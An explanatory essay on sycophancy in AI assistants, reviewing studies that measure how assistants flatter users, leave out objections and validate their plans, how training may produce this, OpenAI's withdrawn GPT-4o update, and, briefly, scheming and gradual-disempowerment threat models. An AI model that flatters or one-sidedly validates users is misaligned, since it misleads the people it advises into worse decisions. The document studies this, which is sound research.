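# Small harms from agreeable AI assistants, added up over millions of everyday decisions

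## What is the worry, and why does it need no scheming machine?

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. More than a billion people use them, and many ask them for advice. Researchers have found that these assistants tend to side with whoever is asking, and call this sycophancy. The effect is slight in most conversations. The worry is that, repeated over millions of decisions about health, money, work and family, it could leave people making worse decisions overall without anybody noticing.

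Suppose a nurse is leaning towards buying a car from a colleague. She tells an AI assistant that this would save her about £2,000 compared with a dealer, and asks whether it sounds sensible. The assistant says yes, because she knows the seller, avoids the dealer's margin, and can ask about the car's history directly. It also usefully reminds her to check the service records. Everything in the reply is true, but it leaves out that a private buyer usually has much weaker legal protection than a dealer's customer if the gearbox fails in the second month, and that her dispute would then be with someone she works beside every day. She buys the car, and it is most likely fine.

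### What counts as sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a tendency to "excessively agree with, flatter, or validate" the user. The word "excessively" limits the term to agreement, flattery or validation beyond what the evidence warrants, so an assistant that agrees with a correct statement is not being sycophantic.

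Earlier research mostly tested whether a model would give way to a user on facts that anyone can look up, such as the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues added the idea of social sycophancy, in which the assistant affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. An assistant can do this even while disagreeing with what the user says. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the assistant answers that she did what was right for her, the reply contradicts her statement but still validates her. Social sycophancy is also harder to detect, because there is no reference answer to a question such as who was right in a quarrel with a sister.

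The nurse received mild validation, meaning sycophancy weak enough to go unnoticed in one conversation. It may be a soft yes, a missing objection, or more points in favour than against. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured a case of it. The 1,500 participants stated which way they leaned on a decision before getting any advice, and some of them then discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the initial leaning than against it. Because it did offer some arguments against, someone reading a single transcript might well have thought the answer balanced.

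An assistant can even validate a user's view without expressing approval. In the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who states a view of a situation and asks what to do next. An assistant that offers suggestions without questioning that view implicitly accepts it. The researchers left such cases out of their main count to keep their estimate conservative.

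False reassurance, a related term, means approval of a plan or belief that a competent and frank adviser would have questioned. A friend who knew about cars would probably have asked the nurse what she would do if the gearbox failed, so the reply she got plausibly counts. The term applies whatever the cause, so an assistant with no information about consumer law could give false reassurance out of ignorance, without any tendency to please.

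Three other things look like sycophancy. The first is warranted agreement, where the user has thought the matter through and is right. The second is emotional support, which acknowledges a feeling, as when an assistant tells the nurse that anyone would be fed up after the car's third breakdown. This becomes sycophancy only when the assistant also approves her plan out of sympathy, though a warm reply can easily blur that boundary. The third is factual error, where the assistant gets something like the car's market price wrong for reasons unrelated to what she hopes to hear.

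A practical way to separate these is to keep the facts the same and reverse the user's leaning. If the nurse had written that she was leaning towards the dealer, would the assistant have praised the warranty and left out the £2,000? If the advice changes to match her leaning, it is sycophantic; if it doesn't, any fault in it is an ordinary error. Conlon and Schwardmann applied this test to 54 other models, sending each one 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions, with one leaning each way. Sycophancy is a pattern in how an assistant behaves over many conversations, and a single transcript can't establish it because a warranted yes and a sycophantic yes may be identical word for word.

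### The argument in five premises

Mild validation adds up to a serious harm only if five things are true. Each is a separate claim that could turn out false, and the following sections cover the evidence for and against each one.

1. Assistants lean towards the user.
2. The lean runs in the same direction across users.
3. The lean moves decisions.
4. The moved decisions are worse than they would have been under a stated comparator.
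5. Nothing downstream corrects them.

"The same direction" means towards whatever each user already favours. If one person is inclined to buy a car privately and another to use a dealer, a sycophantic assistant encourages both. If some assistants encouraged people and others argued with them about equally often, the effects would partly offset each other, roughly as random mistakes do. A shared tendency to encourage doesn't offset in this way, but it needn't show up as a trend in anything people usually count. More people on both sides would go ahead without hearing the best reason to hesitate, while private car sales would not rise.

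Whether an agreeable assistant makes decisions worse depends on what it is compared with, and much of the disagreement in the literature seems to come from this. Researchers could compare it with no adviser, a human adviser, a neutral assistant or a challenging one. On her own, the nurse might have bought the same car without checking the service records, in which case the assistant helped her. It may have left her worse off than a blunt friend would have. Whether it left her worse off than an average friend, who also likes to be liked, is unclear.

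Published experiments differ in whether they compare using an assistant with not using one. Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that endorsed people's conduct in a conflict with one that disapproved of it, and found that the endorsed participants were more certain they were right. They had no neutral condition, partly because people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Their result is therefore good evidence of how the two kinds of assistant differ, but it doesn't directly show the effect of using an assistant at all. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbot with no chat.

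Bad decisions can be corrected in many ways. A mechanic inspects the car, a spouse objects, a committee reviews a manager's proposal, or a person learns from one choice before making a similar one the next year. When these checks are strong, an objection that the assistant doesn't raise may waste only a little time. But the person may not get another chance to hear it if the choice is private, rare and hard to reverse.

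Each premise needs its own evidence, because proof of sycophancy is not proof of harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot clearly leaned towards the user, and a version instructed to be more sycophantic had a measurably different effect on choices. Yet overall the conversations pulled people away from their initial leanings, bringing choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread; researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.) On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. The experiment therefore supported the claims that assistants lean towards users and that the lean influences people, but the claim that people decide worse failed, at least when the alternative was having no adviser.

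### How many people ask

The total harm depends on how many decisions pass through these systems, and that number is large. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, up 200 million in two months. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) attributes these figures to an interview with Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product. In February, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. However, Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that, according to OpenAI's own research, one person with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once.

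ChatGPT requests have shifted towards advice. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from OpenAI's data that practical advice now makes up 28.1% of requests, more than any other category. A companion article, Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026), puts work at 32.2% of requests on consumer plans, down from 51.6%. Even within work, decisions are now the leading use in the United States. The data exclude employer-provided accounts, so they understate professional use, but they suggest that the typical request for advice comes from a private person with no colleague checking the answer.

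OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a broader range of tasks, the longer they have had it. Some of this use is personal. In surveys that Cheng and colleagues cite, nearly a third of American teenagers say they have talked to an AI instead of a person for serious conversations, and nearly half of American adults under 30 say they have asked one for relationship advice.

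AI use is uneven across the world. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to guide, puts adoption above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Nobody has published a count of real decisions, as opposed to requests. If only one ChatGPT account in a hundred brought a consequential decision in a given week, that would still be 12 million decisions. Whether a small average effect on that many decisions deserves concern depends on the total harm and how it is distributed. Small benefits would add up in the same way.

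News coverage has focused on acute cases, in which a chatbot reinforced a delusion or a conversation preceded self-harm. Bengio and colleagues report that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania, though they find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. The harm discussed here would be spread across everyone else, with people who are well and ask reasonable questions making some slightly worse decisions.

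### A harm without misuse or hidden goals

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, how it happens, and where someone could stop it. Two threat models dominate discussion of advanced AI. In one, a person uses the system for a bad purpose. In the other, the system pursues a goal that its developers never intended. In the most troubling version of the second, the system schemes, hiding its goal and behaving well for as long as anyone can check.

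The nurse's conversation contains neither. She asked an honest question. The assistant had no stake in which car she bought and concealed nothing. It gave the sort of answer that people tend to rate highly, and it did so largely because of how companies train these systems. An AI system could have aims of its own, but the argument doesn't depend on that. It doesn't depend on forecasts about future abilities either, since it concerns systems already on people's phones.

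Safety practices would miss a case like the nurse's. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers usually check whether a model has dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests, and watch for misuse after release. Her request was harmless, so there was nothing to refuse, and the reply called for no dangerous capability. A monitor looking for bad actors would pass over her, and an evaluator looking for deception would find only true sentences. Systems for reporting AI incidents wouldn't help much either, because they depend on someone noticing an incident. If the gearbox does fail, she will blame the car, the colleague or her luck, and she has little reason to think of a pleasant exchange with an assistant two months before.

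Developers can measure a model's tendency to agree by checking how often it endorses what users propose. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require audits of this kind before release, arguing that sycophancy is a distinct and currently unregulated category of harm. But when this tendency leads to a worse outcome for a particular person, the link goes unnoticed. To find it, researchers have to compare groups of people who received different advice, much as epidemiologists compare groups with different exposure to a weak pollutant.

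That invisibility is also a reason to be more sceptical. A harm that leaves no trace in any single case can't be told apart from no harm in that case, so the absence of incidents is not evidence for the worry. Those who think the total is large have to show it in a comparison.

It helps that an agreeable assistant, unlike a scheming one, has no reason to evade correction. If a developer decides to make its assistant blunter, the obstacles are technical difficulty and the risk of annoying customers.

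### Earlier accounts of gradual harm

The idea that AI could do harm with nobody at fault is some years old. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting every risk into misuse or accident. They argued that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the culprit or the faulty machine, when the causal chain is often much longer. They proposed a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the environment and incentives in which people act. With an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Their historical example was the European railway system before 1914. Its interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, and on one disputed reading of the history, this helped turn a set of defensive decisions into a world war, even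 though the trains ran as designed.

Agreeable assistants fit this description because competent people use a working product for its intended purpose and may still end up worse off. The worry is much narrower than the structural risks Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind, which included nuclear instability, monopoly and mass displacement of workers. They also assumed that in many structural problems the danger would stay about the same even if a single actor behaved differently. That assumption fits assistants badly, because a few companies supply most of them, and when one company retrains a model with a billion users, its tendency to agree changes for all of them at once. Competition may push companies back towards agreeableness, but the evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the sycophantic assistant, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the more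 sycophantic version less than the ordinary one.

A second early form of this worry is about measurement. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, observed that trial and error is a powerful way to reach any goal whose success shows up quickly in numbers. One can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and keeping those that work. It is harder to learn this way how to help Bob find out whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick signal shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap between what is easy to measure and what people want. His examples include persuading someone versus helping them see what is true, and reducing a feeling of uncertainty versus increasing knowledge.

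An assistant's situation is close to these examples. A company can find out within seconds whether the nurse liked the reply. It may take a year to become clear whether she bought the right car, and the company will almost certainly never find out. Christiano's story continues to a society steered less and less by human intentions and more and more by systems that optimise proxies, possibly with no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Another part of the story adds systems that seek influence for themselves. The worry about agreeable assistants relies only on the first step, the gap between approval and benefit.

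Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that AI could disempower humanity without any "coordinated power-seeking" by machines. They claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, which gives everyone some leverage without anybody planning it. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both forms of influence weaken. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, as when firms that profit from automation use their wealth to shape law and opinion. In their view, the process ends with humanity permanently unable to command resources or affect outcomes.

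That account depends on AI replacing people, but the worry about sycophancy does not. The nurse still chooses and buys the car herself, but her choice may be a little worse than it could have been. That could happen even if people kept all their power.

This worry is closest in form to the accumulative hypothesis in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. Most writers have pictured it as a sudden, decisive event caused by a very powerful system. Kasirzadeh describes another route, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The disruptions interact. A loss of trust, for example, makes institutions more fragile, which makes the next shock worse. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the view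 of the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

Ord's excluded case describes the present worry rather well. The small losses only have to add up. They needn't reinforce one another, cross a threshold or end in collapse. The result could be slightly worse judgement among very many people. This claim is less dramatic than Kasirzadeh's and easier to defend, since it depends on fewer things going wrong together. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The present worry doesn't need that assumption, because the harm from slightly worse decisions could keep growing even if no company ever released a better model.

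Bengio and colleagues raise a harder criticism. They consider whether disruptions to individual autonomy might accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross thresholds with broader effects. They call such possibilities "highly speculative" and say there are no good empirical methods for detecting or measuring the aggregate. Their writing group included Kasirzadeh, as well as Douglas and Duvenaud, two of the researchers who proposed gradual disempowerment, so the judgement is unlikely to reflect a lack of sympathy for the idea. Dropping the thresholds and simply adding up the harms removes some of the speculation, but the lack of methods is just as much of a problem for the sum. For now, anyone who wants to estimate it has to build the estimate from the separate premises, starting with how far assistants lean towards agreement, if at all.

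## How much do assistants over-agree, and where does it come from?

The most quoted figure on sycophancy is that AI models affirm users' actions 49% more often than humans do. Cheng and colleagues arrived at it by giving 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify every reply as explicitly endorsing what the user had done or planned, explicitly declining to endorse it, or taking no clear side. Of the human replies that took a side, 39% endorsed the user's action or plan.

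The "49%" is a gap in percentage points. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues lists counts for each model, which give an average endorsement rate of 87%, ranging from 77% for a small Mistral model to 94% for DeepSeek-V3. That average is about 48 points above the human advisers' rate and more than double it. If the 49% were a relative increase, the models would endorse users only about 58% of the time.

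These percentages leave out most of the replies. Depending on the model, 57% to 86% of replies took no explicit side, compared with 68% of human replies. Across all replies, the models explicitly endorsed the user in about 25% of cases and humans in 12%, though Mistral-7B and Qwen were at about the human rate. The difference was larger for objections, with humans explicitly declining to endorse the user in 19% of replies and the models in only 3%. So the models' typical fault is failing to object more than praising too much, as in the nurse's conversation about the car.

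The labels behind these counts are imperfect. Two people who checked a sample agreed on only 49% of replies when choosing among four labels, one of which was implicit endorsement. They agreed on 84% when they only had to tell explicit endorsement from its opposite, so Cheng and colleagues based their main figure on that distinction. When the researchers counted in other ways, almost every model still endorsed users more than humans did.

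Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on each post said the poster was, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In one post, visitors to a park had found no bins and left their rubbish hanging from a tree branch. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". The top comment pointed out that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

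The human baseline in this test is 0% only because the researchers selected posts in which Reddit had condemned the poster, and a model that answered at random would have scored 50%. The result shows that models often excuse these people, but not whether they do so from a tendency to please or from poor judgement. A stricter test is to give the model each side's account of the same quarrel in turn. In ELEPHANT, a 2026 benchmark of social sycophancy, Cheng, Yu and colleagues use 1,591 such pairs of accounts and count a model's answers as sycophantic when it absolves both parties.

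The third set of prompts is probably the least informative, though it sounds the most alarming. It contained 6,560 sentences from a Reddit advice forum that described potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having already posted some documents. Among replies that took a side, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen and 29% for Claude to 71% for DeepSeek. There was no human comparison, and a single sentence gives a model little context on which to base an objection. GPT-5 took no side on 92% of the statements, so its score of 57% means it explicitly endorsed about 4% of them.

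The researchers ran all these tests between March and August 2025. Companies have since released several generations of models, so the exact rates describe the older models tested.

### Is Reddit a fair yardstick?

An assistant can look agreeable because the people it is compared with are harsh. Of the 3,027 human replies to the general advice requests, 39 came from professional advice columnists and the rest came from Reddit. The researchers mostly used replies that other Reddit users had voted for. One reply they quote starts "It sounds bad because it's bad" and goes on to call the person asking deluded. Few friends would put it like that, and readers may vote for such a reply partly because it is entertaining.

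Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that being argumentative is the norm on Reddit. Cheng and colleagues had partly anticipated this criticism. They repeated the r/AmITheAsshole analysis with judgements from paid online workers and reported that the finding held. That check doesn't cover the general advice requests, which produced the 49% figure.

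Maier and colleagues compared how often AI and human advisers affirmed people's plans. They entered people in a lottery with a £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before the final decision, some participants discussed it in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, and others with another participant. Both kinds of adviser had similar instructions. The AI affirmed the user's plan, explicitly or implicitly, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The AI never openly challenged the plan, and only 3% of the human advisers did.

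This 87% matches the earlier one by coincidence, because Cheng and colleagues left implicit affirmation out of their main figure. Even with politer human advisers, the gap was 40 points, nearly as large as the one measured against Reddit.

The study covers one model and one decision, and almost any split of £97 is defensible, so there was little to object to. The AI also wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisers, so it had far more room for an affirming remark. The human advisers were also strangers earning a fee. A friend might well affirm more than they did, in which case 47% is too low a baseline for comparing an assistant with the people users would otherwise ask.

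Maier and colleagues also conclude that the model accommodated each user's perspective. When they asked it how to divide the money with no user present, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In live conversations, it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost the same as the £36 that human advisers suggested. A model's answer in a test with no user may therefore be quite different from the advice it gives in conversation. The final donations did not differ measurably between the groups.

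### Measuring without human advisers

Conlon and Schwardmann avoided the problem of choosing human advisers by comparing what a chatbot told people who leaned in opposite directions. They listed 201 considerations that might come up in their 30 decisions. For a decision about how much paid work to take on, the list included the high hourly wage on one side and boredom on the other. A second model then recorded which of these considerations the chatbot raised in each conversation, and research assistants checked a sample.

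On average, 62% of the considerations supported the user's initial leaning, which is equivalent to the 63% surplus of supporting arguments described earlier. A consideration was 29 percentage points more likely to come up if it favoured the user's side. Users could have caused some of this by steering the conversation, so the researchers also analysed the chatbot's first reply to a fixed opening message separately. The difference was still 23 points.

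This is probably the best available measure of mild validation, since it captures both the agreement in a reply and the objections left out. The chatbot did not always favor the user's leaning, and in one of the 30 decisions it offered significantly more arguments against that leaning than for it.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their experiment, with no clear trend over time. That is mildly reassuring, because early research had suggested the problem would grow. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Models have since become much more capable but, on Conlon and Schwardmann's measure, not steadily more agreeable. Their comparison dates from the spring of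 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since.

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy: giving the model a biography of the user, asking it "Are you sure?", planting misleading words in a question, pairing an image with a false description, and having a second model grade the replies. None of the benchmarks they reviewed measured how people perceive the replies. Batzner and colleagues argue that sycophancy means behaviour intended to win human approval, so a study without human judges should use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

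Later studies give mixed evidence on whether people notice when an assistant over-agrees. Participants in the study by Maier and colleagues rated the AI's advice as more aligned with their opinion and more reassuring than human advice, by 0.63 standard deviations. But the more sycophantic they found an adviser, the less manipulative they thought it was. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, 7% of people who had talked to an endorsing assistant spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked to a disapproving one.

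If people often mistake validation for objectivity, a measure based on their perceptions will miss some over-agreement. Their perceptions are still useful because they show how easily over-agreement goes unnoticed. Reversing the user's leaning is a better test of whether assistants agree more than the evidence warrants.

### How training could produce agreement

Companies train assistants in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to answer like an assistant, using examples of requests paired with good replies. Next, in preference training, people, or models standing in for them, compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one.

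In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the classic form of preference training, developers first build a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict which reply a rater would choose and gives its prediction as a score. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the assistant using the chosen and rejected replies themselves, without a reward model. Once the assistant is on sale, the company can also see which replies users rate highly and whether users come back, and may use that information in the next round of training.

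Training can amplify a slight bias among raters. Suppose raters see two replies to the nurse who wants to buy her colleague's car. One says yes, and the other asks what she would do if the gearbox failed. If 55 out of 100 raters choose the yes, a standard reward model learns to score it about 0.2 higher, which is the natural logarithm of the odds (55 to 45). Training then pushes the assistant towards whatever scores higher. With nothing to restrain it, the assistant would end up saying yes almost every time, although 45% of raters preferred the question. Developers normally penalise large departures from the earlier version of the model, so the real effect should be weaker.

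Preference training became the standard explanation for sycophancy largely because of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants on free-form writing tasks. They found widespread sycophancy, and found that both people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply. If raters reward agreement, it seems natural that preference training would teach it. Many later papers repeated this explanation, but few tested whether models were already sycophantic before preference training.

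### A challenge to the standard explanation

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring the same models after each stage. This requires developers to publish the intermediate versions, so the researchers used three open families of fairly small models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

Three tests each measured a different kind of sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user disputes it. A test by Perez and colleagues describes a user's background and beliefs to the model, then measures how often it sides with that user on a matter of opinion; 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, which includes validating the user's emotions and failing to question how the user frames a problem. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies at each stage.

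| Test | Model | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
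| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. By the end of fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Social sycophancy rose most during fine-tuning, by 27 to 35 points.

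The models gave up correct answers most often straight after pre-training, before anyone had trained them to please. This may be because a pre-trained model continues a dialogue the way such dialogues usually go, and in human writing people often give way when corrected. That seems a likelier explanation than a learned habit of seeking approval. These scores are less reliable than the later ones, though, because pre-trained models produce more garbled replies, which the researchers tried to filter out.

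Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. They gave each model 450 questions with two possible answers, one that agreed with the user and one that did not, and recorded the model's internal activity for both. The average difference was a pattern of activity associated with agreeing. To test whether this pattern affected replies, they added it to the model's activity while it was writing. On a 100-point scale, SmolLM3's replies became about 27 points more sycophantic and Tülu 3's about 20 points, but OLMo 3's barely changed.

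Next they measured how strongly each set of training data activated the pattern. Fine-tuning and preference data had similar averages, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning. Many of the high-scoring examples involved named characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased", while the low-scoring ones were drier and more factual. This evidence is only suggestive, because a large number of examples doesn't necessarily have a large effect, and the researchers did not retrain a model without the suspect data to see whether it became less sycophantic.

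The study is strong evidence against the idea that sycophancy begins with preference training, at least in these models. Human preferences may still have contributed, for reasons that Yang and colleagues partly give. More advanced models that had been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so the small models could have learned from them the agreement that human raters once rewarded. And in all three model families, the replies that raters chose activated the agreeing pattern more than the ones they rejected, as the older explanation predicts.

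Later stages of training can also affect agreement a good deal. OLMo 3's answers agreed with the user's view on 80% of opinion questions after fine-tuning and 94% at release. Most of that increase came during a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which has no obvious connection to flattery.

The most important limitation is that these developers did preference training with direct methods on a fixed set of comparisons. None of the three models' preference stages used a reward model or ratings from millions of customers. Both are common in commercial products, and according to the older explanation, they should be where most of the over-agreement comes from.

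Another experiment supports the idea that fine-tuning alone can make a model more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that fine-tuning models to sound warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, 2026). This fits the cheerful vocabulary that Yang and colleagues found in the high-scoring data. A company that only wants its assistant to sound friendly may also make it agree with users somewhat more.

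### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI itself described the best-known case of customer feedback changing an assistant's behaviour. In late April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* said the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a few days later, was more specific. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI concluded that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

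The second account also explained why OpenAI went ahead with the release. The model had done well in the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy.

This is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But unlike the study by Yang and colleagues, it concerns a large commercial model and real customers. Both explanations can be right, since fine-tuning may set the ordinary level of agreement and reward signals may then raise or lower it. OpenAI's remark that its main signal had been holding sycophancy down fits the cases in the table where preference training reduced the score.

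The April update worsened GPT-4o's existing tendency to over-agree. Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024, well before the update, and found that it endorsed the user in 91% of the replies that took a side. Few people had complained about that earlier version, but they noticed the April one because its flattery was so obvious.

### Do users want it?

Yang and colleagues cite research in which truthfulness was what people most often said they wanted from AI. Results have been less consistent in experiments that let people try different assistants.

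Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated replies that endorsed their conduct 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved of it. They also trusted the endorsing assistant more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. In the live chats, where people discussed a real quarrel of their own, the researchers had instructed the other assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which it did politely. Most people would strongly dislike such replies even so, so a 9% difference in rated quality in those chats is rather small.

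In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had each of 500 participants briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the agreeing assistant, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random.

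People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to praise its objectivity. Novelty does not fully explain the sycophantic assistant's appeal. In a separate three-week experiment, participants who talked repeatedly to a sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than participants with a neutral or challenging one did.

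The neutral assistant in these experiments was plainer than any on the market. Language models tend to validate users without being told to, so the researchers had a second model remove the validating language from each of its replies. The experiment therefore shows that most people prefer an agreeable assistant to one whose validating language has been deliberately removed, though 45% preferred one of the other two assistants.

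In an apparent contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Participants were also somewhat less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this is weak. Their answers about using it again had consequences, because for a randomly chosen 1% of participants the answer could determine which chatbot they got later.

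The results probably differ partly because the teams made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with neutrality and challenge. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's side, and their more sycophantic version raised this to 77%. All three findings would make sense if people like some validation but tire of too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best.

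The subject of the conversation could also explain it. Many of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were problems such as estimating a tax bill or dividing a budget, often with a bonus for a good answer. People with money at stake have a reason to value an objection, whereas someone describing a quarrel with a sister may mainly want to feel understood and has no correct answer to check the advice against. Conlon and Schwardmann tested both chatbots on a wide range of decisions, including moral ones, but none was a conflict from the participant's own life. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would also dislike extra validation when discussing their own conflicts.

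Maier and colleagues found that people strongly preferred AI advice to human advice, but this is weak evidence that people like being agreed with. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each. The AI also wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers did, offered more facts about the charity and explained its recommendations more often. People may have preferred it for any of those reasons.

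Some users seem to want more validation than the average person. Yang and colleagues mention the backlash OpenAI faced from people who had come to depend on GPT-4o. A company could serve these users by letting customers choose an assistant's personality, without changing the default for everyone else.

The evidence on demand among typical users suggests that competition won't push assistants towards ever more obvious flattery, which would also explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend. But competition gives companies little reason to remove the existing lean towards agreement. A fully neutral assistant would risk losing customers to one that agreed a little, and customers who can't easily tell validation from objectivity are unlikely to ask for neutrality.

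## What do people do with advice that agrees with them?

Psychologists studied how people use advice long before AI assistants existed. Most of their experiments concern advice that differs from what a person already thinks, or machines that give wrong answers. Their results still support some predictions about an adviser that tends to agree with whoever is asking, and they show why the usual measures of bad advice would miss such an adviser's effects.

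### How far advice moves people

The standard method is the judge-adviser experiment. A participant, the judge, first estimates something uncertain, such as a price. The experimenter then shows the judge an adviser's estimate, and the judge gives a final answer. Researchers usually summarise the result as the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the adviser's that the judge moves:

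weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the nurse thinks her colleague's car is worth £6,000, a mechanic tells her £5,000, and she settles on £5,700. She has moved £300 out of a possible £1,000, so her weight on advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the mechanic, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted his figure.

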